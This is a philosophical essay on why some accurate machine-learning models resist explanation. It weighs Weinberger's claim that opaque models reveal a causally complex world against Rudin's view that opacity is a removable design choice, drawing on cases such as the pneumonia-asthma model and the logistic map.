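# Why some accurate models resist explanation: complex causes in the world, or a removable cost of how models are built

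## What it means for an accurate model to be opaque

A predictive model is opaque if people cannot trace its outputs to reasons they understand, even with full access to its code and numbers. Some very accurate models are opaque, and people disagree about why. David Weinberger, who writes on technology and knowledge, takes their success as a sign that the world's causes are too many and too interdependent for anyone to explain particular cases (the world-complexity view). The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin holds that for many problems there is an equally accurate model that people can read, so opacity comes from how developers choose and train their models (the removable trade-off view).

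### Models fitted to past cases

A predictive model takes recorded facts about a case (its inputs) and returns a guess about something not yet known (its output). If a bank wants to know whether an applicant will repay a loan, the inputs might include income, existing debts, years in the present job and missed payments. A learned model is one whose details a computer program has fitted to records of past cases, such as the bank's files on how earlier loans turned out.

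The result can be as plain as a list of rules. Here is an invented one for the loan task:

1. If the applicant missed a payment in the past year, predict default.
2. Otherwise, if existing debts exceed half of yearly income, predict default.
3. Otherwise, if the applicant has held the same job for over three years, predict repayment.
4. Otherwise, if the loan is smaller than one month's income, predict repayment.
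5. Otherwise, predict default.

A clerk can apply this list in under a minute. An applicant with no missed payments but debts of 60 percent of her income can see that line 2 decided her case. She can also see that the answer would have been different if she had smaller debts and either more time in her job or a very small loan. The list is an interpretable model, which means a person can follow how it gets from input to output.

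A neural network does the same job by arithmetic. It consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results together with an offset, and replaces a negative total with zero:

h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Each layer's values are the inputs to the next, and the last layer produces a single number, which the bank reads as the risk of default. Each part of the formula is simple, but even a modest network with twenty inputs and two layers of a hundred units has 12,301 adjustable numbers, and each input reaches the output by 10,000 routes. Large networks have billions of weights.

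Nobody types these numbers in. As Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, describes the work, developers choose the general design of the network, the learning procedure and the data, but they do not typically decide what values the weights end up with. Training does that. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, sets out the idea in mathematical terms. There is some unknown function f that connects inputs to outcomes, and training searches for a function f̂ that comes close to it. A loss L measures how far a prediction lies from the recorded outcome, and the aim is to make the average loss small:

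R(f̂) = E[L(f̂(X), Y)]

where X stands for the inputs, Y for the outcomes, and E for the average over cases. The program starts from arbitrary weights, calculates for each weight which way a small change would lower the loss, nudges all of them in that direction, and repeats this a great many times. At no stage does anyone write down a rule about debts or jobs.

A model's training accuracy, the share of right answers on the files used to fit it, can be badly misleading. A model that simply stored every old file would score 100 percent and be useless for the next applicant. Developers therefore hold back a random portion of the files and measure the share of right answers there, which is the test accuracy. Here, an accurate model means one that does well on cases that were not used in its training. Duede notes that a good test score gives real but limited support, since most disciplines typically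 don't accept past success alone as sufficient justification. The score also carries over only to new cases that resemble the old ones. Test accuracy is still useful in the dispute about opacity because anyone can measure it without knowing how the model works.

### Opaque to whom?

The most widely used definition of opacity comes from work on computer simulation. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". ("Epistemic" means relating to knowledge.) Humphreys had in mind simulations whose steps are so fast and numerous that no person or group could reproduce them. He used the term essential opacity for a stronger condition, in which the person's own nature makes it impossible for them to know all the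 relevant elements.

Philosophers disagree about what "impossible" means in the definition of essential opacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), in its 2026 revision, reports the philosopher Ramón Alvarado's view that essential opacity is different in kind from ordinary opacity and insurmountable for any agent of the same nature. Zednik takes the impossibility to be practical, due to limited time, money and computing power, so better tools could reduce it. Humphreys himself wrote that the opacity of the relation between model and application would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that only a computer can now work through, which fits Zednik's reading rather well.

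Because the definition mentions a person, the same model can be opaque to one person and clear enough to another. Zednik illustrates this with a system for assessing loan risk, where different elements of the system are relevant to different people. A bank teller needs to know only what sort of entry goes into the income and date-of-birth fields and which output to pass to the back office, and the teller can know both. An engineer who has to improve the system needs to know about the variables between input and output. A regulator has to establish whether the system complies with anti-discrimination law, and the applicant may just want to know why the bank refused her.

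A model can also be opaque because it is secret, which is a separate problem. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, cite COMPAS, an algorithm that United States courts use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending. It is a black box to outsiders because it is proprietary, and its documentation indicates that complexity is not the cause. Publishing such a model would do much to make it understandable. The problem is harder when an expert has full access to a model and still cannot tell why it gave a particular answer.

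With neural networks this is the usual situation. Duede observes that in a mathematical sense they are fully transparent: anyone with access can inspect every weight on every connection, and a computer can carry out every calculation. What people lack is a way to read the weights as being about anything. In an ordinary linear model,

y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

the number β₁ belongs to a named input such as income, and it gives the change in the prediction when income rises by one unit and the rest stays fixed. A weight between two units deep inside a network usually has no such reading. Zednik adds that single weights may be the wrong place to look in any case. Many deep networks contain representations of abstract features that do not map neatly onto individual weights, and knowing those representations would arguably explain more than a printout of all the numbers.

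A model can be opaque even if each of its parts is readable. Every line in a million-line rule list could be as readable as the five above, but nobody could keep the whole list in mind.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, raises a related objection to Humphreys's definition, which is that it is unclear which elements count as relevant. If they are large chunks of the computation, such as the state of a simulated system at a given moment, there may be few enough for a scientist to know. If they are single additions, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each of them matters. Either way, the simulation might not count as opaque.

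His more telling point comes from a thought experiment about Susan, a super-scientist who knows and has checked every relevant step of a simulation. She may still fail to understand how the steps fit together, or what would have happened if one of them had gone differently. Beisbart's real example is a run of HadCM3, a climate model of the British Met Office, which gave a rise in average sea level of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Scientists can easily explain the figure in one way, by citing the starting conditions, the model's equations and the evidence that the program solves them properly. But it is extremely difficult to infer how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently. Beisbart therefore proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This suits the loan network better than Humphreys's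 wording, because someone could read through every multiplication behind a refusal and still not know what the refusal depended on.

### Three kinds of not knowing

"We don't know how it works" can mean at least three things: we don't know how the finished model computes its answers, how training produced that model, or why the phenomenon it predicts happens.

Anders Søgaard, whose terms Doboszewski and Elder report, separates the two kinds of opacity that concern the model. Inference-opacity is ignorance of why a network gives a certain output for a certain input. Training-opacity is ignorance of why its weights took the values they did, given the training data. Either can occur without the other. Anyone can work out the answers of a two-weight network by hand, but if it was trained on files in a random order that nobody recorded, nobody can reconstruct why the weights came out at exactly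 those values. A program might also fit an enormous rule list by simple counting, so that a patient person could recover each number in it from the files but still be unable to follow the list as a whole. Stein and Raidl discuss ignorance about training under the name learning opacity.

Understanding a model doesn't necessarily explain the phenomenon it predicts. The five-line list is completely transparent, but it explains almost nothing about why people default on loans. Line 3 links a long time in one job to repayment. This may be because a steady job brings a steady income, or because the kind of person who stays in a job also tends to pay debts. The list predicts equally well in either case.

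Florian Boge divides opacity differently. As Doboszewski and Elder summarise him, one dimension concerns *how* a network learns and the other *what* it learns. The "how" is close to Søgaard's training-opacity. The "what" concerns the patterns in the data that the predictions depend on, and lies somewhere between the workings of the model and the workings of the world. If engineers discovered that the loan network was using addresses and spending to detect which applicants worked in shrinking industries, that would reduce the "what" opacity a good deal. It would also suggest that job loss explains the defaults, but somebody would still have to check that explanation against other evidence.

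Researchers who don't distinguish between these can misidentify the source of a problem. Doboszewski and Elder examine proposals to use machine learning on observations of black holes, including Sagittarius A*, at the centre of our galaxy. They find that some of the proposals raise problems, but they trace these to bias and opacity in the upstream physical simulations, not to the opacity of the learned models. They see the opacity of the Sagittarius A* simulations as a sign that physicists' current understanding of the models of that source is limited.

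In the wider dispute, Weinberger draws conclusions about the world from how successful models compute, while Rudin's claim is primarily about the models themselves. Someone could accept Rudin's claim without knowing why people default on loans.

### Where opacity comes from, and whether it can go

Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity, reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) describes opacity as a design feature of large language models, the networks behind chatbots: neither users nor engineers can follow the steps behind an output in real time. The essay sets aside how much of this opacity comes from features of physical reality and how much merely results from weighing drawbacks against benefits. On that question, the world-complexity view holds that a model is hard to understand because the thing it predicts has so many interacting causes, while the removable trade-off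 view holds that the difficulty comes from how people built the model.

A model's opacity alone does not show whether it resists explanation because of complex causes in the world or because of how it was built. Beisbart mentions Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules about their neighbours. The rules are easy to state, but it is very hard to understand how they produce the patterns that arise. So a process can be hard to understand without having a long list of hidden causes.

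Whether anyone can remove the opacity is a separate question. Zednik distinguishes between analysing a finished network until people understand it and changing how networks are built so that opacity never arises. Either approach counts here only if the model stays accurate, since anyone can remove opacity by switching to a worse model. Philosophers of simulation have already debated a version of this question. Beisbart reports Julian Newman's suggestion that well-constructed software may avoid opacity, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Nicole Saam's point that some processes are opaque simply because they are complex, rather than because of sloppy modelling.

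It is tempting to assume that opacity with its source in the world must be permanent and that opacity of our own making must be curable. Neither follows, and so there are four positions:

| Source of the opacity | Removable with little or no loss of accuracy | Not removable without real loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The world | The causes are many and entangled, but people can find a simpler description that predicts as well | The world-complexity view |
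| How people build models | The removable trade-off view | Another method might have given a readable model, but nobody can find one that performs as well |

The two unnamed positions deserve to be taken seriously. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a mountain of tape in which nobody could recognise temperature or turbulence. The difficulty comes from the world, since the glass does contain that many molecules. But physicists have the concept of temperature, and for many purposes a thermometer reading is all they need. Someone could hold that human affairs are also complex underneath, but that a short description will predict them well once somebody finds it.

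The remaining position is more pessimistic: opacity might be an accident of training by many small adjustments, reflecting nothing deep about the world, and still be unavoidable because every readable alternative performs worse. It could be unavoidable only for now or permanently, and Humphreys's remark about exact solutions is a reason to distinguish the two.

People can also take different positions on different models. Someone might think that a short list of rules would be enough to decide loan applications, but that no such list will ever translate a novel.

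## The argument that success reveals a complex world

Both sides of the dispute accept that some opaque models predict well. Weinberger thinks this success is itself evidence about the world.

Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, three researchers at Google, presented an earlier and more modest version of the idea in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). They observed that neat formulas like F = ma had not solved problems involving people, such as understanding language. They advised researchers to embrace the complexity of such problems and let algorithms build models from the large amounts of noisy data that people produce. This is advice about method, and it concerns only problems involving people. Weinberger extends the idea to human metabolism, car crashes and falling leaves, and draws a conclusion about what is real.

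### DeepMetab and the two narratives

In his 2021 essay for Aeon, Weinberger imagines DeepMetab, a learned model that is good at predicting how the human body will react to combinations of causes. Doctors, researchers and hypochondriacs all ask it "What if?" questions. It becomes the most important source of knowledge about the body, although nobody can understand how it produces its output.

Weinberger describes two possible narratives about such models. In the first, inexplicability is a drawback that people often have to accept to get useful predictions. In the second, it is "not a drawback but a truth", and the models work because they relate more data, in finer detail, than other systems can, without having to be explainable to humans. DeepMetab would be equally useful either way, so its usefulness doesn't show which narrative is right.

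Weinberger takes the second narrative seriously because of the kind of generalisation that a learned model contains. People can understand a traditional law and apply it to a new case themselves. But a learned model might find that a pattern of veins in a retinal scan predicts arthritis only if fifty other factors in the health record have specific values, and those factors can vary depending on how they interrelate. Nobody could apply this to a patient without running the model. Weinberger accepts that there are laws but thinks the particulars overwhelm them, so that even applying the laws to a falling coin with complete accuracy would take the knowledge of Laplace's demon, an imaginary intellect that knows the state of everything.

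A later article, *A Plea for Inexplicability* (Weinberger, 2023), makes the step from a model's success to a claim about the world most clearly. Weinberger argues that the last two words matter most in the worry "We don't know how it works." If a model works though nobody knows how, he takes the obvious implication to be that it has captured something true about the world that is too complex to explain. Everyday life is full of what he calls accidents, events that are fully determined but whose causes are too many and too connected for anyone to untangle. Machine learning handles them surprisingly well because it can derive useful probabilities from large sets of tiny relationships.

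Weinberger hedges this inference a good deal. He immediately adds "Not that that's always the case", since something can be inexplicable just because nobody has found the intelligible explanation yet. He claims only that a model's complexity *sometimes* reflects complexity in the data, which in turn reflects complexity in the world. He also supports efforts to make models more interpretable and expects those efforts to get more powerful, though perhaps not powerful enough. In *Dust Rising*, on his blog Joho the Blog, he says that he has little sense of whether he got the ideas of the Aeon essay right, and that none of the dozen or so people who read drafts agreed with it entirely.

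*Knowing without Understanding* (Weinberger, 2023), a set of slides for an October 2023 talk, lists two reasons to embrace inexplicability: success and truth. Someone who regards opacity as a drawback can accept the first, since success is a good reason to use a model, but getting from success to truth takes an argument.

### The argument in numbered steps

Weinberger writes as an essayist and doesn't number his premises. One way to reconstruct the argument is this:

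1. The model predicts unseen cases well.
2. It does so because it has captured real structure in the phenomenon.
3. That structure is causal.
4. No much simpler model would predict as well.
5. Therefore, the causes of the phenomenon are too many and too interdependent for specific explanation, that is, for an account of why a particular case came out as it did that names a manageable number of factors.

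The first three premises are close to things he says. He says nothing like premise 4, but the argument needs it. If a short list of rules predicted as well as DeepMetab, DeepMetab's opacity would be a feature of the model and would reveal nothing about metabolism. He in effect admits that premise 4 is sometimes false when he says that people may not have discovered the intelligible explanation.

### What good predictions show

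DeepMetab is imaginary, so it predicts well by stipulation. Deep Patient is a similar but real model, a neural network that researchers at Mount Sinai in New York trained on the medical records of over 700,000 people. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan 2022) reports that the researchers tested it on 76,214 patients with records from 1980 to 2013, comparing its predictions for 78 medical problems with the new diagnoses doctors made in 2014. Predictive accuracy rose by 15 percent, and the network did well even on schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict. Joel Dudley, one of its makers, said "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work".

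But the network had trouble predicting diabetes without complications, which ought to have been easy. The researchers suspected that because doctors often screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, the frequency of tests doesn't separate future diabetics from anyone else. This suggests that some of the network's success with other diseases came from doctors' decisions to order tests, since a doctor who orders an unusual test often already suspects something. A network that relies on those decisions may do worse at a hospital where doctors order tests differently. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) is about failures of this general kind. A defender of Weinberger can reply that only models that keep predicting well in new places should count as successes. That standard is reasonable, but it leaves fewer models to support the argument.

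A model's success on unseen cases does reveal something about the world. Suppose that arthritis depended on fifty yes-or-no factors, and that each combination of factors had its own arbitrary outcome. There would be 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. Records on all eight billion people alive would cover fewer than one in 100,000 of them and would not help predict the rest. A model could predict new patients well only if similar combinations tended to have similar outcomes, or if real patients fell into relatively few combinations. So if DeepMetab works, metabolism must be fairly orderly. This supports premise 2, but it also makes it harder to conclude that the world is chaotic, because the order that allows a model to generalise might also allow a person to describe the pattern briefly.

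### Sullivan and Boge on what a network can explain

A model can capture real structure without capturing the structure people are interested in. Sullivan argues that the main limit on understanding is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, and that opacity matters much less.

Her simplest example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70 percent of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves, the board is segregated. The model shows how segregation *could* arise from mild individual preferences, without institutional racism. It doesn't show that any real city became segregated this way, and knowing more about the program that moves the coins wouldn't establish this. Researchers needed evidence about why people actually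 move, and some limited evidence came only years later.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One detects melanoma in photographs of skin. Dermatologists already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network can add to their understanding. Deep Patient falls between the other two in how much it adds to understanding, because nobody knows why many of the patterns it relies on are associated with later disease. The third network classifies people as gay or straight from dating-site photographs. Given five photographs of each person, it picked out the gay member of a pair with 91 percent accuracy for men and 83 percent for women. Its makers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. But they themselves noted that many of the features it tracked were cultural, such as grooming and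 profile-picture conventions, which have nothing to do with hormones in the womb.

All three networks captured something real, since differences in grooming habits are real. So premise 2 is easy to satisfy, but people can't tell from a network's success which part of the world its predictions depend on. Sullivan's view also casts doubt on the argument's conclusion. If outside evidence can turn an opaque network into a source of understanding, people may be able to explain a phenomenon even if they can't explain the network.

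One might object that in the melanoma case the explanation comes from dermatology and the network only sorts. Sullivan answers that a model is still useful for explaining once the link is secure. She adds that even if models are just temporary tools, looking further inside them doesn't improve understanding of the phenomenon. Her answer is less convincing for single cases. Suppose we had all the evidence for the link, and Deep Patient predicted that a patient had a high risk of schizophrenia. A doctor would still need to know which entries in the patient's record produced that prediction before she could use it to explain anything about the patient.

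Florian Boge, whose two dimensions of opacity came up earlier, thinks that part of the obstacle lies in the network itself. He compares networks with traditional models such as the equation for a damped spring:

x″ + γx′ + ω²x = 0

Here x is the position of the mass on the spring, γ reflects friction, and ω sets the frequency. A physicist can use the equation to work out what more friction would do. The weights of a trained network, like the loan network, generally have no such meaning, and people interpret only its inputs and outputs. Boge concludes that a trained network is an instrument for prediction and does not by itself explain anything.

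Opacity can't be the whole reason for this, because some perfectly readable formulas have the same limitation. The Rydberg formula gives the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits:

1/λ = R(1/n₁² − 1/n₂²)

It is short and accurate, but it doesn't explain why the wavelengths have the values they do. Niels Bohr's model of the atom explained those values.

Boge and Sullivan disagree less than it seems. Boge thinks people can learn about mechanisms from a network if they work out what its outputs represent and connect this to background knowledge. He regards that as compatible with Sullivan's view. He is more pessimistic about networks that find something no existing theory has concepts for, since scientists would not know what to connect the network to.

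His position counts against Weinberger's argument. If the weights don't represent anything about the phenomenon, then a network with billions of tangled weights is no sign of billions of tangled causes. In one of Boge's examples from particle physics, researchers trained a network on simulated collisions to recognise traces of a new particle. They then reweighted the data so that the particle's reconstructed mass no longer carried any information. In one version of the experiment, the network could then no longer tell the new particle from the background. So the network had captured real structure, as premise 2 requires. But physicists can calculate the mass from the total energy and momentum of the particles that the new particle decays into, using m² = E² − p² (in units where the speed of light is 1).

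A defender might say that a successful network understands the phenomenon even if people don't. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that deep learning systems often do achieve a kind of systematic understanding. The people who consult DeepMetab might have some understanding too. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) uses a notion of understanding that requires only a grasp of connections within a domain, and those connections may be merely probabilistic. Both ideas support premise 2, but neither shows how complicated the captured structure is.

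### Asthma and pneumonia

The claim that the structure is causal (premise 3) has a standard test case, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe. In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of records they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted inputs. (The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5.)

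Another program in the project produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. In the AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls that the doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but said the pattern was probably real. Hospitals had probably admitted asthmatic patients immediately, perhaps straight to intensive care, and people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble and seek help sooner.

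Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose that with ordinary care 15 in 100 asthmatic patients would die, against 11 in 100 of the others, and that intensive care prevents three deaths in five. If all the asthmatics go to intensive care and everybody else gets ordinary care, the records will show 6 deaths per 100 asthmatics:

P(death | asthma, usual practice) = 0.06, which is below 0.11

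P(death | asthma, ordinary care) = 0.15, which is above 0.11

A model that rates asthmatics as low-risk is right about these records, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to discharge would send home the people who most needed treatment. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) attributes the mistake to the choice of what to predict. The project needed the risk of death if all patients received the same quality of care, but the records gave the risk under the care they actually received. In a talk, Caruana (2022) similarly said that the uncorrected model was good for health insurers but needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment.

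The model was accurate and the pattern was real. The best reply for Weinberger's side is that the pattern was also causal. Asthma led to intensive care, and intensive care prevented deaths, so in those hospitals asthma did change a patient's chances of survival. Weinberger can accept this, because he has never denied causality. In his KMWorld column *Approximately causal*, he writes that causes determine where every scrap of confetti lands at a parade, although nobody could monitor them all.

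This reply saves premise 3 by weakening it. Most stable patterns have causes of some kind, but the argument also needs the model's complexity to match that of the causes, and in the pneumonia project the two may not have matched. The doctors could explain the asthma pattern at a project meeting, but they had the chance only because one of the methods produced readable rules. The researchers were certain that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they decided against using the networks on patients because the networks might contain other dangerous patterns that nobody could see.

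In 2015 Caruana and colleagues fitted a more accurate readable model to the records of 14,199 of these patients. It has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where g turns the probability of death into a risk score, each fⱼ is a graph for one input, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of inputs. Asthma lowered the score again, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The graph for heart rate looked strange, because risk did not seem to vary at all between 40 and 120 beats per minute. It turned out that no patient had a recorded heart rate in that range. Staff had apparently entered zero whenever the rate was normal. In an opaque model, the same quirk would have been one more tangle, and someone might have put it down to the complexity of the human heart.

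Weinberger's side could answer that hospital routines and forms are part of the world too. They are, but DeepMetab was meant to model metabolism. If models like it are partly modeling hospitals, their complexity is weak evidence that the body is too complex to explain.

If researchers added the intensity of care as an input and retrained the model, it would probably show asthma raising the risk, according to *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018). *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) warns that adding such inputs may not be enough, partly because treatment can be a step between the illness and the outcome.

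### What premise 4 requires

Premise 4 compares the opaque model with every model that a person could follow. Let f̂ be the opaque model, S the set of all readable models, and R the average loss on new cases, as before. The premise says that

min R(f) for f in S > R(f̂) + ε

where ε is the largest loss of accuracy that still counts as small. In words, even the best readable model does noticeably worse.

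The claim that no readable model could perform as well as an opaque one is hard to establish because it covers models that nobody has tried. A single counterexample would refute it. Failed attempts to find one make the claim more likely, but how much more depends on how hard people searched and on the size of the problem's Rashomon set, which is the set of models with nearly equal accuracy.

The premise also needs a limit on how large a readable model may be. The 2015 pneumonia model has 56 graphs and heat maps, which a doctor could go through in an afternoon. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees. In a later comparison on the same number of patients, *GAM Changer* (2021) reports 0.853 for a readable model of this family and 0.850 for XGBoost, which also combines many trees. The 2015 comparison did not include a neural network, but earlier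 neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, which would put them roughly level with the readable model.

Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, is harder to classify. It nearly matched the best opaque method (0.7833 against 0.7835), but it has 4,456 terms. They call it intelligible because only a small fraction of the terms usually matters for any one patient. Someone who thinks a readable model must be simple enough to understand as a whole would say that nobody has yet found one that performs as well as the opaque method on this task.

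S must also include models that use new quantities calculated from the same data. Boge reports another particle-physics study in which a deep network did well with basic measurements alone. Shallower networks and decision trees did much better when physicists also supplied derived quantities such as a particle's mass. A simple model may therefore fail only because nobody has thought of the right quantity to give it.

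Even if premise 4 is true of some model, the conclusion follows only if people can't explain a single case without a readable model of all such cases. That is doubtful, since investigators explain individual car crashes without being able to predict crashes in general.

Weinberger's best defence is that he says "sometimes", so premise 4 needs to hold for only some successful models. It would be surprising if it held for none. But an opaque model predicts equally well whether or not a readable one could match it, so its success can't show whether one could.

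## Whether determined events must be predictable or explicable

Besides the success of models, Weinberger argues from everyday accidents, which he regards as fully determined but too complicated to explain. He observes that people could forecast the New Horizons probe's flight past Pluto to within minutes, but nobody can say exactly what brought a particular group of strangers to the same crosswalk, or why a restaurant ran out of eggplant parmigiana. It can sound contradictory to say that an event's causes fully determine it and that nobody can explain it.

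An event is determined if the earlier state of the world and the laws of nature allow no other outcome. It is caused if something brought it about. It is predictable to someone who can work it out beforehand, and explicable to someone who can find out why it happened. Determinism and causation depend only on the world, while predictability and explicability also depend on a person's data, time and abilities. Weinberger's description is therefore coherent, but whatever makes accidents unpredictable may not also make them inexplicable. He tends to treat the two together, as when he writes that nobody can predict or explain the fall of a coin with complete accuracy.

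### Laplace's intelligence

The best-known statement of determinism comes from Laplace (1902), in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, the English translation of a book that grew out of a lecture he gave in 1795. Laplace regards the present state of the universe as the effect of the state before it and the cause of the state after it. He imagines an intelligence, which later writers call Laplace's demon, that knows all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it at one instant, and is vast enough to analyse these data. For this intelligence, "nothing would be uncertain and the future, as the past, would be present".

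In modern notation, let s(t) be the complete state of the world at time t. Determinism says that the laws of nature supply a function F such that

s(t) = F(s(t₀), t − t₀)

for every time t after t₀. To predict s(t), the demon needs the function F, the exact state s(t₀), and the power to do the calculation. Anyone who lacks one of these cannot make the prediction, but the future state still follows from the present one.

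Laplace knew that people lack all three in most matters. He wrote that the human mind will always remain infinitely far from such an intelligence, and that astronomy gives only a feeble idea of it. The astronomer Clairaut calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb Halley's comet and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun near the beginning of April 1759. Laplace says observation confirmed this. He held that a molecule of air follows a path as certain as a planet's orbit, and that the only difference between them comes from our ignorance.

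He likewise treats probability as relative partly to ignorance and partly to knowledge. Suppose one of three urns, A, B and C, holds only black balls and the other two hold only white ones. Someone who knows only this should assign a probability of one third to drawing a black ball from C. If she learns that A holds white balls, the probability rises to one half, and if she then learns the same about B, it rises to one, although the contents of C haven't changed.

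One state can determine another without causing it, although Laplace makes determinism sound like a thesis about causes when he describes the present state as the effect of the past and the cause of the future. In Newton's mechanics, the positions and velocities of the planets tomorrow determine their positions today, just as today's determine tomorrow's. Laplace's demon can therefore calculate the past as well as the future, but this does not mean that tomorrow's state causes today's.

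### A one-line rule that defeats long forecasts

Even someone who knows the laws may be unable to predict for long. Pardo-Guerra (2026), in *Machine Demons*, notes that small measurement errors grow over time in chaotic systems, so that even the long-term fate of a single particle is highly uncertain. A rule with one variable is enough to show this:

xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ)

The calculation starts with a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by one minus itself, multiplies the result by 4, and repeats with the new number. The table shows the results for two starting values that differ by one millionth.

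| Step | Start at 0.200000 | Start at 0.200001 | Gap (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200000 | 0.200001 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.640000 | 0.640002 | 0.000002 |
| 2 | 0.921600 | 0.921597 | 0.000003 |
| 3 | 0.289014 | 0.289023 | 0.000009 |
| 4 | 0.821939 | 0.821955 | 0.00002 |
| 5 | 0.585421 | 0.585381 | 0.00004 |
| 10 | 0.147837 | 0.148746 | 0.0009 |
| 15 | 0.003936 | 0.010723 | 0.007 |
| 18 | 0.231730 | 0.544455 | 0.3 |
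| 20 | 0.820014 | 0.031369 | 0.8 |

The gap between the two series shrinks at some steps, but on average it roughly doubles with each step until it is about as large as it can get. By step 20, one series is near the top of the range and the other is near the bottom. By then, someone who had measured the starting value to within a millionth would know almost nothing about where the series was.

A little trigonometry shows where the doubling comes from. Write x as sin²θ, where θ is an angle. Then

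4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ)

so each step simply doubles the angle. The two starting values correspond to angles about 0.00000125 radians apart. After 20 doublings the difference is about 1.3 radians, and a quarter turn, which is 1.57 radians, is enough to take x all the way from 0 to 1. Measuring the start more precisely helps only slowly, since every extra decimal place extends the forecast by three or four steps. A forecast 100 steps ahead would need more than 30 correct decimal places.

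Yet people understand this system very well. The formula sin²(2ⁿθ) gives the value after n steps directly. Some deterministic rules seem to have no such shortcut, a property Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility. Mathematicians can also work out how often the series visits each part of the range. From almost any starting value, it spends about 20.5 percent of its steps below 0.1, the same share above 0.9, and only about 6.4 percent between 0.45 and 0.55. The doubling of the angle at each step fully explains why two nearly equal starting values end up so far apart.

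So a failure of prediction is no evidence that an event has many causes, and it doesn't show that a model is opaque. Suppose a neural network learned this rule from pairs of successive values, with errors of about one in a million. Its predictions would be almost perfect one step ahead and useless 25 steps ahead, but so would those of a person who applied the exact rule to a starting value rounded to six decimal places.

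The same distinction applies to Weinberger's coin, which he imagines falling from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. Calculating exactly how long it takes to fall would require accounting for everything from the air stirred by nearby pigeons to the pull of distant stars. But he also says that an explanation only has to be accurate enough for the task that motivates it. By that standard, the height of the tower, gravity and air resistance explain the coin's fall, and the pigeons' effect is too small to matter. If the crowd in the crosswalk is inexplicable, it must be for some reason other than the impossibility of forecasting it exactly.

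Prediction can also fail without any measurement error. Suppose a box with a red light and a green light is built to receive any forecast of its next flash and then flash the other colour. The box is fully determined and easy to explain, but any forecast it receives will be wrong. Even Laplace's demon could predict the flash only by withholding the forecast from the box.

The opposite case, prediction without explanation, worries scientists who use machine learning. Boge, Grünke and Hillerbrand (2022), in *Minds and Machines Special Issue*, give the example of AlphaFold2, DeepMind's neural network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. In a test of such methods, its predictions overlapped with the experimentally determined shapes by about 90 percent on average. But Greg Bowman, who directs the protein-simulation project Folding@home, pointed out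 that AlphaFold2 predicts the finished shape without explaining how the protein folds into it.

### Causes that do not guarantee their effects

If explaining an event meant showing that it had to happen, only determined events could be explained. Many philosophers have thought of causes in roughly this way. *What does Causality have to do with Necessity?* recounts Elizabeth Anscombe's observation that Aristotle, Spinoza and Hobbes, who agreed on little else, all tied causality closely to necessity.

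In *Causality and determination*, a lecture first given at Cambridge in 1971, Anscombe (2002) argued that necessity is not part of what "cause" means. She held that an effect derives from its cause, and that it can do so even if the cause could have failed to produce it. The study notes *Anscombe view of causality* quote her example of a person who has exactly one contact with someone suffering from a contagious disease and then falls ill with it. We suppose that the patient caught the disease from that contact, but a doctor asked beforehand whether this would happen could only have said "maybe". So people can know the cause of an event without knowing any law under which it had to happen.

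The blog post *causal necessity* (2014), on Understanding Society, reports a similar point from Stephen Mumford and Rani Lill Anjum's book *Getting Causes from Powers*. Striking a match causes it to light, but a struck match sometimes fails to light, because something can always go wrong.

A determinist would reply that if one contact led to illness and another didn't, there must have been a further difference, such as the dose of the virus or the state of the person's immune system. Anscombe answers that the determinist assumes this without showing it. I think the determinist is probably right about diseases and matches, so those examples alone don't show that any actual cause leaves its effect open. They still show that people can identify causes without first settling whether those causes determine their effects, which is enough for her claim about what "cause" means.

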